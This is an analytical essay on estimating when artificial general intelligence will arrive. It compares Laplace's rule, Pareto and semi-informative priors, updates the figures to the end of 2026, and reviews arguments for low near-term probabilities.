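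*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) gives three arguments for a Pareto distribution. The first applies Laplace's rule to an unknown hazard rate. The second uses dimensional analysis. If the time elapsed is the only quantity measured in years, a forecast can depend only on the ratio of future to past time. The third uses stable distributions, which arise when many independent random quantities are added together. Most stable distributions have Pareto-like tails.

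However, Fallenstein and Mennen were forecasting when researchers would have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI needed, not when AGI would arrive. *New Paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, compares this to predicting when an aircraft will start taxiing to the runway rather than when it will take off. Forecasters still disagree by decades, so researchers arguably don't have that clear idea yet. AGI cannot come before they do, because its arrival would settle how much progress was needed. On Fallenstein and Mennen's argument, the 12.5%, 22.2% and 41.7% are therefore upper limits on the probability of AGI.

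They also concluded that a Pareto distribution justifies much more emphasis on short-term plans than a less skewed distribution with the same median. With a median wait of 70 years, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 years gives only a 2.3% chance of success in the first ten years, against 12.5% for the Pareto. If AGI took far longer than expected, a forecaster using the normal distribution would also, oddly, become ever more confident that it would arrive in the next year. Davidson credits this point to Fallenstein and Mennen.

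### A 50% chance in the first year

The most serious objection to Laplace's rule is that it would have given far too high a chance of AGI if applied in 1956. With no failures yet, the rule puts the chance at 1/2 in the first year and 10/11, or 91%, within ten years. Nobody should have believed that, because very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in a decade.

The error remains even after the years of failure are counted. Someone who had good reason in 1956 to doubt that AGI was close would have two reasons for doubt today, the original one and the 70 years of failure since. Laplace's rule accounts for only the second. To correct this, Davidson chooses a lower starting probability based on comparable technologies.

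The same mistake is easier to see with buildings. If a new building has stood for a month, Laplace's rule gives it about an even chance of falling within the next two months. Davidson's later post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* uses the example of the Gherkin, a London tower finished in 2003, which the rule would have given a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. The rule leaves out the common knowledge that buildings usually stand for decades.

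Laplace would probably have agreed that the rule of succession is for people who know nothing else about the event. Right after the sunrise calculation, his essay adds that the odds are "incomparably greater" for anyone who understands why the sun rises. Everyone forecasting AGI knows more than how much time has passed.

The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative to the uniform prior for representing ignorance, puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. It still gives an 82% chance of AGI in the first ten years, but it responds more strongly to failure. After 70 years without AGI, it gives only a 6.4% chance for the next ten.

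### Years, months and the time-invariant rule

The probability from Laplace's rule also depends on the length of a trial. For the first ten years of AI research, the rule gives an 83% chance of success with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. After 70 years without success, trial length matters very little. Switching from one-year to one-month trials raises the chance of success in the next ten years from 12.3% to 12.5%.

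*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes the problem by replacing the chance per trial with a rate, the average number of events per unit of time. Its prior stays the same whether the rate is per year or per day. If S events have happened in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T) to the power of −S.

When S is zero, as it is for AGI, the formula gives a 100% chance that the event never happens. Sevilla and Erdil call this absurd and recommend adding one imaginary success to S. They derive this correction both by making Laplace's trials infinitely short and by using a simple version of Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that favours simpler explanations. The chance of no AGI in the next ten years then becomes 1/(1 + 10/70), or 87.5%, which leaves a 12.5% chance of AGI, the same as under the Pareto prior.

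Sevilla and Erdil's rule solves the problem of units, but its answer for AGI depends heavily on the imaginary success. It also gives worse estimates early on. One month into AI research, it would have given a 99% chance of AGI within ten years. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the rule is unsuitable when the record is much shorter than the forecast, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Davidson similarly objects that Pareto priors make success in the year after one failed year exactly as likely as success in the thirty years after thirty failed ones.

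### Choosing when to start the clock

The count should begin when success first became much more likely. For example, a count of the years the Gherkin has gone without collapsing should begin when it was built. For AGI, 1956 is a natural start date, but Davidson also tried 1800, for the industrial revolution, and 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. In 2020, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 7% with the 1800 start and 43% with the 2000 start. These start dates now give 4.2% and 27.0%.

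Davidson's post suggests averaging over several plausible start dates. A simple average of 1800, 1956 and 2000 gives a probability of 14.5% by 2036. The post also mentions giving less weight to start dates that made the lack of success to date more surprising. This favours 2000, because only 26 years of failure count against it, and raises the average to 21.5%. The start date therefore matters much more than the choice between years and months.

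### No room for "never"

All of these formulas approach 100% as k grows, so they imply that AGI will eventually arrive. Adding some probability that AGI is impossible has a large effect. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster gave 10% to "impossible" and used Laplace's rule for the other 90%. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without AGI was only 1 in 71, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of "impossible" to 89% and lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 1.4%.

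The jump to 89% is a poor reason to think AGI is impossible, because it happens only when the prior makes early success very likely, as Laplace's rule does. In the earlier example with a constant hazard, the same 10% probability of impossibility rose only to 15.5%. Anyone who wants to allow for "never" therefore also has to fix the rule's starting probability of success.

| Prior at the end of 2026 | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2076 |
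|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, yearly trials from 1956 | 12.3% | 22.0% | 41.3% |
| Laplace, monthly trials from 1956 | 12.5% | 22.2% | 41.6% |
| Gott, Pareto, and Sevilla and Erdil | 12.5% | 22.2% | 41.7% |
| Jeffreys prior, yearly trials from 1956 | 6.4% | 11.8% | 23.6% |
| Laplace from 1800 | 4.2% | 8.1% | 18.1% |
| Laplace from 2000 | 27.0% | 42.6% | 64.9% |
| Laplace from 1956, with 10% on "never" | 1.4% | 2.5% | 4.6% |

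### What elapsed time leaves out

These figures would be the same if the best AI in 2026 could only play draughts. They would also be the same for DeepMind's "Competent" level as for machines that can do every human job, provided that neither exists yet and both are counted from the same year. Davidson points out that Laplace's rule applies to AGI in the same way as to building a ladder to the moon or touching a goat.

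The rule also gives each year the same chance of success, even though the money, researchers and computing power behind AI have grown enormously. Applied at the end of 1966, after ten years without AGI, it gives a 48% chance of AGI within the next ten years, almost four times today's figure. It is hard to believe that AGI was closer then than now.

### What the prior is good for

An elapsed-time prior is reasonable when the main reason to expect something to last is that it has lasted so far. Davidson thinks this may be true of Christianity, which has lasted 2,000 years. It was never quite true of the absence of AGI, and it is much less true now that we have so much evidence about what AI can do.

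The prior is still useful for judging how much the long record of failure should count. After 70 years without success, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving in the next ten years, and the Jeffreys prior gives 6%. Some people argue that researchers have been promising AGI for so long that it has almost no chance of arriving in that time, but under these priors the record of failure alone doesn't justify a probability below 1%. A sceptic needs another reason, such as having thought from the beginning that AGI was extremely difficult or impossible.

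It also shows how much evidence it takes to justify a high forecast. Laplace's figure for 2036 is equivalent to odds of 10 to 71. A forecaster who starts there and ends up at 50% must think that the evidence from AI progress is about seven times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't.

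## Priors built from comparable technologies and research effort

In 2021 Davidson built a prior that avoids the overly high probability Laplace's rule gives to success in the early years of research. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who learns only how much effort goes into AI research each year and whether AGI exists yet. This person knows how long comparable inventions took but has never seen a modern AI system. Davidson called the result a semi-informative prior and put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 8%. With inputs for the end of 2026, the same method gives about 4% by 2036, 7% by 2046 and 13% by 2076.

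### The first-trial probability

Davidson replaces Laplace's 50% chance of success in the first year with a first-trial probability of 1/m, and the forecaster chooses m by looking at comparable cases. After N failed trials, the formulas are:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(N + m)

chance of success within the next k trials = k/(N + m + k − 1)

With m = 2, these formulas reduce to Laplace's. The chance of success reaches 50% after m − 1 trials, so someone who used a first-trial probability of 1/300 (m = 300) in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2255.

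By the end of 2026, 70 yearly trials had failed. With m = 300, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/370, and the chance by 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. At the end of 2020, the same calculation gave a chance by 2036 of 16/379, or 4.2%. The estimate fell only because the time remaining shrank from sixteen years to ten.

If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300, seventy years without it lower that chance to 1/370, a fall of less than a fifth. Under Laplace's rule, the same seventy years lower it from 1/2 to 1/72. Someone who always expected AGI to take centuries therefore learns little from its absence so far. In this framework, a very low forecast comes almost entirely from an initial belief that AGI would be extremely hard.

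### Virtual successes and the start date

Laplace's rule starts with one imaginary, or "virtual", success and one virtual failure before the first real trial. Setting m = 300 gives one virtual success and 299 virtual failures. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly real failures lower the estimate. After N real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(m + N/v).

Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/100 a year. With a tenth of a virtual success, fifty years of failure lower the estimate to 1/600. Davidson thought this was too large a change, because fifty years of failure would not be very surprising at 1/100 a year. With ten virtual successes, a century of failure lowers the estimate only to 1/110. He thought this was too small a change, because at 1/100 a year a century of failure has only about a 37% probability. With one virtual success, the estimate after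 a century is 1/200. He settled on values between 0.5 and 1. If the starting estimate is 1/300 a year, using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 lowers the probability by 2036 from 2.6% to 2.2%, and by 2076 from 11.9% to 9.8%.

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the work, connected the number of virtual successes to the choice of comparable cases. If AGI clearly resembled one group of inventions that were all about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident about its difficulty and use more virtual successes. If it loosely resembles several groups that differ widely in difficulty, the forecaster should use fewer.

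The start date matters much less here than under Laplace's rule, where moving it from 1800 to 2000 raised the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 27%. With m = 300, a start in 2000 gives 3.0%. One could also argue for a start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Technology advanced so slowly for most of that time that the years should be weighted by technological progress. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then amounts to about 139 modern years, and the probability by 2036 falls only to 1.9%.

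### Four reference classes

To choose m, Davidson used four reference classes, or sets of similar past cases. He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Such fields have a good record. In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, but by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb and by 1951 a nuclear power plant. No powered aircraft had made a sustained, controlled flight before 1900, but people walked on the moon in 1969. The eleven such advances on Davidson's list took a median of 75 years to complete.

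That list is biased, because people remember the goals that scientists reached. To allow for this, he lowered his estimate of the chance of AGI within a century of research to 25%, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/300. A more optimistic assumption of a 50% chance within fifty years gives 1/50. He also thought the chance within fifty years should be at least 5%, which gives a minimum first-trial probability of about 1/1000.

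Past transformative technologies suggest an upper limit on the annual probability of AGI. AGI could change work and society as much as farming or industry did, and on this count only two such changes have occurred in about 10,000 years. The average of one every 5,000 years understates the current chance, because technological progress is far faster now than in the Stone Age. If the chance of a transformative technology in a given year is proportional to that year's general technological progress, it was between 1/130 and 1/40 in 1957. AGI is only one of the technologies that could qualify, so its chance should be lower. Davidson set the limit at 1/100.

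This argument puts a number on the common objection that AGI would be too momentous to be plausible. But the number depends heavily on what counts as transformative. Adding electricity as a third case would raise the range to between 1/87 and 1/27. Someone who thinks AGI would matter more than the industrial revolution has no past cases to estimate from.

The class of other exciting technologies is a check on the method. If AGI gets a decent chance because it is the goal of a scientific field, other such goals should get one too. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age as examples. If scientists are working on ten potentially transformative technologies, and it would be surprising if they finished even one in the next two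 decades, then each can have at most about a 5% chance per decade. Davidson derived a limit of 1/100 from this, or 1/300 on a stricter version, but put little trust in either figure.

Mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being settled in the next year. The comparison makes sense if AGI needs one deep insight, but building AGI is probably not much like proving a theorem, so this class got the least weight.

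This prior deserves even less weight now. In November 2026, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The 1/170 rate comes from a time when mathematicians worked without such help. How quickly conjectures are resolved now depends partly on how good AI is, which is the evidence this kind of prior is supposed to exclude.

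The table applies each limit to the three horizons, counting yearly trials from 1956 to the end of 2026.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2076 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a scientific field | At least 1/1000 | At least 0.9% | At least 1.8% | At least 4.5% | Most |
| Transformative technologies | At most 1/100 | At most 5.6% | At most 10.6% | At most 22.8% | Some |
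| Other exciting technologies | At most 1/100 | At most 5.6% | At most 10.6% | At most 22.8% | Little |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% | 7.7% | 17.3% | Least |

Davidson combined the estimates from the four reference classes by judgment rather than by formula. He put the first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100 and chose 1/300 as the central value, "perhaps higher". This matches his conservative estimate for scientific fields, so the other three classes mostly serve to rule out higher values. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a probability of AGI of 2.6% by 2036, 5.1% by 2046 and 11.9% by 2076.

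### Counting researchers

Davidson defines trials by percentage growth in the total research done so far. A calendar year is a poor unit of effort when a field is growing quickly. Counting each year of one researcher's work as a trial would double a field's annual chance of success whenever the field doubled in size, however hard the remaining problems were.

The reasoning comes from a standard economic model of research:

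rate of progress = constant × number of researchers × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. As long as φ is below 1, which the history of research supports, A is proportional to a fixed power of total research. If φ is 0.5, for example, A grows with the square of total research, so 1% more research raises A by about 2%. If every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then every 1% rise in total research also has a constant, unknown chance of producing it.

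The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. A field growing at roughly that rate (4% in the simplified version) gets one trial a year, which leaves the forecast unchanged. For AI, Davidson used 11% growth, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers over the twenty years to 2019. Estimates from other sources ranged from 3% to 21%. Growth of 11% gives about 2.5 trials a year, which raised the central estimate, as of 2021, of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

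If the field has kept growing at 11% a year, about 174 trials had failed by the end of 2026 and another 25 will take place by 2036, which gives a 5.0% probability of AGI by then. Growth cannot stay at 11% for fifty years, because the field would become more than 180 times as large. If growth falls to 4.3% after 2036, as the 2021 calculation assumed, the probability is 8.6% by 2046 and 15.0% by 2076.

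### Counting computing power

The third kind of trial is an increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. To compare computing power with researchers, Davidson used an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that over seven years better methods cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Total research roughly doubled in that time. One doubling of research was therefore equivalent to about five doublings of computing power, so a trial defined as a 4% increase in researchers corresponds to an increase of about 20% in computing power.

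The count starts with the computing power that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 100 billion, and the largest training run, for OpenAI's GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. Together, the fall in price and the rise in spending amount to about 223 trials.

The central assumption for the years to 2036 was that computing would become 100 times cheaper and spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion. This gives 55 more trials. With m = 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 55/577, or about 9.5%.

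Davidson's overall estimate for computing power was higher, at 15%, because it also averaged in three versions that estimate how much computing AGI needs from the human brain or evolution. Two of these start counting failures only when a training run uses as much computing as a brain does in about two weeks. Training runs passed that threshold so recently that almost no failures count against these two versions.

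### Combining the rival versions

Nobody knows which way of counting trials is right, so Davidson gave each a weight. The weights must change as evidence comes in. Suppose a coin toss has decided whether a button makes a popping sound 80% of the time or 1% of the time. Before anyone presses it, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the probability of the 80% setting falls from 50% to about 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%. In the same way, a way of counting that made AGI very likely by now should lose weight to one that did not.

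The central estimate started with 30% on each of the three kinds of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. The low and high estimates changed several inputs at once:

| 2021 inputs and results | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
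| Weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Growth in researchers per year | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Largest training budget by 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Late start dates also had 80% of the weight in the high estimate, compared with 15% in the central estimate. The initial weights were based on intuition.

### What happened to spending

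The $1 billion assumption proved far too low. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP five years earlier, so the largest training run had grown about 1,700-fold, or 4.4-fold a year.

Counting one trial for each 20% increase gives 41 trials. Davidson's central assumption allowed for 55 over sixteen years. If growth continued at the same rate, the total reached 53 by the end of 2026.

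AI companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so any current calculation needs some guesswork. The figures below use these inputs:

- The largest run by the end of 2026 took 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which continues the trend from GPT-3 to Grok 4.
- It cost about $3 billion, based on Grok 4's cost and a modest fall in prices.
- The count so far is 276 failed trials, starting from $1 of computing in 1956.
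- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years.
- The first-trial probability is 1/300.
- Spending on the largest run either stays at $3 billion or rises to $100 billion by 2036 and then stops growing.

If spending stays flat, only falling prices produce new trials, about 15 per decade. The probability of AGI is then 2.6% by 2036, 5.0% by 2046 and 11.7% by 2076, nearly the same as with calendar years. If spending rises to $100 billion, the probabilities are 5.6%, 7.9% and 14.2%. These depend somewhat on the guess about the size of the largest run in 2026. If it were still the size of Grok 4's, more of the growth would lie ahead, and the probability by 2036 with $100 billion of spending would be 7.7%.

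The forecast for 2036 went down after computing power grew much faster than expected. The method treats each increase in computing power as a chance of producing AGI, so fast growth raises the probability while it is still in the future, but lowers it once it has happened without producing AGI, because those increases then count as failures.

### The framework at the end of 2026

The last three rows of the next table use Davidson's low, central and high sets of weights, including the brain-based versions, and update them for the absence of AGI through 2026. The central row assumes $100 billion of spending by 2036 because $1 billion is out of date. With the original 2021 inputs, the same calculation gives 7.4% by 2036, close to the published 7.5%, which he rounded to 8%.

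| Version, at the end of 2026 | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, m = 100 | 5.6% | 10.6% | 22.8% |
| Calendar years, m = 300 | 2.6% | 5.1% | 11.9% |
| Calendar years, m = 1000 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Researchers, m = 300 | 5.0% | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| Computing power, m = 300, flat spending | 2.6% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Computing power, m = 300, rising spending | 5.6% | 7.9% | 14.2% |
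| Low mix | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Central mix | 4.3% | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| High mix | 9.4% | 14.3% | 23.1% |

In the central mix, the weight on AGI being impossible has risen from 10% to 14%. That is much less than the rise to 89% under Laplace's rule, because none of these versions gave a high probability that AGI would exist by now.

### Trials that depend on each other

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the framework as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are attempts that either succeed or fail, with the same chance of success each time. The framework therefore makes the first year the most likely year for AGI to arrive, even though nobody could have built AGI in 1957 because too much had to be invented first.

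Davidson, who discussed this objection in his reply to Hájek and Strasser, tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Each step has its own unknown difficulty, and researchers can finish at most one per trial. He set the chance of AGI in the first hundred years to match the simple model's. With ten steps, the yearly chance was much lower at first but overtook the simple model's after about fifty years, and the two then stayed within a factor of about two of each other.

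A related model assumes that AGI requires several independent achievements, which can come in any order. As of 2021, it gave a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036 if two achievements are required and 6.9% if a hundred are, compared with 4.2% in the simple model. The probabilities are higher because requiring several achievements makes early success less likely and shifts that probability to later decades.

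These models agree with the simple one only because they contain no information about how many steps are left, so researchers might be on the last one. Knowing that several hard problems remain makes the probability much lower. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of solving one problem between 2021 and 2036 was 20%, so the chance of solving three independent ones was 0.8%. This is probably the best way to defend a very low forecast within the framework, but it requires the problems to be independent. If researchers had already solved 997 of 1,000 problems, the calculation would still give 0.8%, even though so much success would be a good reason to expect the last three to be easier.

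The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, another reviewer, thought changes over time deserved more attention for a different reason. A government hostile to AI research might come to power, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI. Either event would change the chance of success from one year to the next, and it is hard to be sure a model covers all such possibilities.

### The choice of reference class

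AGI belongs to many classes, and they give different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Reviewers suggested several classes that Davidson had not used, such as hard business problems, the time from a technology's first conception to its realisation, and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" like immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Most of these ancient ambitions remain unfulfilled, although one of them, flying to the moon, has been achieved.

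He admitted that all four of his arguments were fairly weak, and that a reasonable person could choose a first-trial probability three times as high or as low. With yearly trials, that range gives a 1.0% to 5.6% probability of AGI by 2036. The words that define the classes, such as "ambitious" and "serious", are also too vague to distinguish between similar definitions of AGI. Strong AGI is probably somewhat easier than AGI as he defined it, but the method provides no way to estimate how much higher its probability should be.

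The method can give AGI decent odds without doing the same for the philosopher's stone, because the inputs are different. Alchemists started centuries ago, hardly anyone works on the problem now, and there is good reason to think the stone can't be made by their methods. AGI has a large and growing research field, and human brains show that general intelligence can exist.

The subjectivity is a real weakness, but some answers are still better supported than others. A 1 in 10,000 probability of AGI by 2036 would require a first-trial probability of about 1 in 100,000, which means the chance of AGI would reach 50% only after 100,000 years of research. None of the classes comes close to supporting that, so someone who holds such a view needs specific evidence about AI.

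The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by complaining that readers of less than ideal mathematical papers have to search for the assumptions. An ideal paper, it says, states them all in the introduction, so a reader who trusts the author can skip the rest. The complaint is reasonable here, since the result under review depends on inputs as varied as the growth in AI papers and the price of computing in 1956.

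### One number or several

Halpern mainly objected to using a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get 50% for heads, although a bettor might want to treat them differently. He preferred to keep a set of probability estimates, each with its own weight, and to choose actions by how much one might regret them.

Suppose an investment in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. If AGI is near in only one of five equally plausible forecasts, investing is worth 0.6 on average, so someone who maximises expected value should not invest. But the worst regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone who wants to limit the worst regret should invest.

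This matters more for deciding what to do about AGI than for estimating its probability. Halpern said he would not bet money on the conclusions, but he thought Davidson's number was as reasonable as any other if one number was needed. His objection is a good reason to look at the low and high rows of the table above as well as the central one.

### What the isolated forecaster has missed

The framework's largest deliberate omission is any information about how capable AI is or how quickly it is improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term figures too high, because AI was still far from being able to run a company, write a novel or do scientific research. He suggested correcting for this by counting some of the coming years in advance as failures to develop AGI. Ruling out AGI until the end of 2025 lowered the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Davidson ruled it out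 until the end of 2028, which roughly halved the estimate.

The updated figures already include the correction for the years up to 2026, which passed without AGI. A further correction is much harder to justify, because AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply. Models still fail most of the index's freelance projects, so someone could reasonably rule out AGI before 2029. With yearly trials and m = 300, however, that would only lower the probability of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 2.1%.

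The omission now probably makes the near-term figures too low. In the computing-power version, the growth from GPT-3 to the models of 2026 counts only as 53 more failures, although AI improved more in those years than in any earlier period of the same length. Someone who came out of isolation at the end of 2026 with a 4% probability of AGI by 2036 should raise that estimate after seeing what the models can do.

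## Reasons given for low near-term probabilities, and the replies

People who have seen what AI can do in 2026 may still think strong AGI unlikely by 2036. Only some of their reasons have held up well over the last two years.

### Ten steps multiplied together

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the probability at 0.4%, the lowest estimate with a detailed argument behind it. Ari Allyn-Feuer was a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%.

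"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) argues that AI can do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour only if ten separate things happen. None of the ten is certain, even if all the earlier ones have happened. The paper multiplies the ten conditional probabilities to estimate the probability of AGI, and gets a tiny number.

| Step | Probability given in 2023 | Position at the end of 2026 |
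|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | Open |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | Open, though partly met in mathematics |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Roughly met for some work AI can already do |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | Open |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Under way |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Not derailed so far |
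| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | Not derailed so far |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | Not derailed so far |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Not derailed so far |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | Not derailed so far |

The ten numbers do multiply to 0.40%. The five technical steps give 1.1%, and the five possible derailments cut that by a factor of 2.7. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any such calculation is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they invite readers to substitute their own numbers. If all ten probabilities were equal, each would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%.

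Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, because the steps may be easy or hard together. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be fairly easy, with an 80% chance of success at each of ten steps, or hard, with a 35% chance at each. The average chance per step is 57.5%, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%. But the correct answer is the average of 0.8^10 and 0.35^10, which is 5.4%. Success at the early steps is evidence that AGI is easy, so the probabilities for later steps should rise towards 80%.

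Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem. They say that their estimate for chip production would be much lower if they did not assume success at the earlier steps. They also argue that regulation and war become more likely as AGI approaches, which lowers the overall probability. The defence is fair in principle, but it is hard to tell whether anyone can mentally adjust in full for the earlier successes they are assuming.

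The 16% for running costs lowers the total more than any other step, and it depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power. They put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more than that. They thought computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve at most 100-fold in fifteen years. AGI would therefore be cheap enough only if it needed about a thousand times less computation than a brain. A bell curve over the powers of ten puts about 17% of the probability at or below that level, which agrees with their figure. But according to a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match the brain. Starting from that estimate, the same calculation gives nearly 80%.

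Prices in 2026 also suggest that 16% was too low. At Claude Fable 5.2's success rate on the Remote Labor Index, each accepted freelance project would cost about $360. That is about $12 per hour of human work if the accepted projects are of mean length, or $31 if they are of median length. Nobody knows yet what it will cost to run an AI that can do the projects Fable 5.2 fails.

Chip production is growing quickly too. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that AI infrastructure had accounted for most of America's GDP growth at the end of 2025. About four of the twenty years have also passed without a derailment. If the risks are spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding all five derailments until 2043 has risen from 38% to 46%.

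Suppose someone now gives 80% to the algorithms, 60% to fast learning, 75% to low costs, 60% to robots and 70% to chips and power. Multiplying these by the 46% gives 7%, about seventeen times the original estimate. This shows that a product of ten guesses can change greatly without an extreme change to any one of them.

The original 0.4% was Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for AI that is cheap, widely used and able to do physical work, not for strong AGI. They would not count a human-level AI that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers if it took enormous computing power to run. Someone who does not require physical work can remove the condition about robots, which raises the 7% to 12%.

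### Seventy years of early predictions

AI researchers have often expected too much too soon. In the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, researchers expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sceptics conclude that today's predictions that AGI will arrive soon are probably wrong too.

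Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied this record in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Their collection had 257 predictions going back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is convenient for a predictor because it is close enough to be exciting but too far away for anyone to check soon.

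Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, a finding sceptics often repeat. AI Impacts later traced the error to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

Self-driving cars have a similar history. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when they would arrive, and graded 27 as too optimistic and four as undecided. Eight of the 31 came from Tesla's chief executive, so the predictions are not all independent. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it was not obvious that AI drivers would match humans on cost and quality even by 2043. Yet by 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. The optimists were right that the cars would work, but expected them too early, some by a few years and others by decades.

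A run of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose someone announces every year that AGI will arrive within twenty years. At the end of 2026, every announcement old enough to check will have failed, whether AGI arrives in 2036 or in 2100. The failures are a reason to ignore this person, but they are not evidence that AGI is far away.

Someone who distrusts all expert predictions should therefore use an estimate that doesn't rely on them, such as the 4% by 2036 from Davidson's framework. The record of expert predictions is no reason to go lower, since experts have also underestimated progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention a 1920 New York Times editorial that said rockets could not work in space, and since 2022 forecasters have often expected AI to reach given test results later than it did.

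### Ideas that nobody has had yet

A more substantial reason for doubt is that AI may lack some essential ideas. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that AGI will need a number of major ideas about intelligence, on the scale of gradient descent (the method of small corrections that trains neural networks), and that people probably don't have all of them yet. On this view, the missing ideas must come from a few very original thinkers, often one after another, so extra chips and staff help only a little.

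Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45% in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. He had little confidence in these numbers, since nobody knows how many ideas are missing.

The obvious reply is that language models can already do a great deal, but Benson-Tilsen thinks people misread this evidence. When a person talks sensibly about an advanced branch of mathematics, listeners rightly assume that they can apply it to new problems. Sensible talk from a language model is weaker evidence of understanding, because developers optimise these models for tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples. A model that writes a good essay also shows that writing essays takes less general intelligence than people thought.

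Benson-Tilsen also argues that the fact that nobody can name an obstacle to AGI does little to show that it is near. For a bridge to hold weight, somebody has to work out how to build it, and it is not enough that nobody can see a reason for it to fall.

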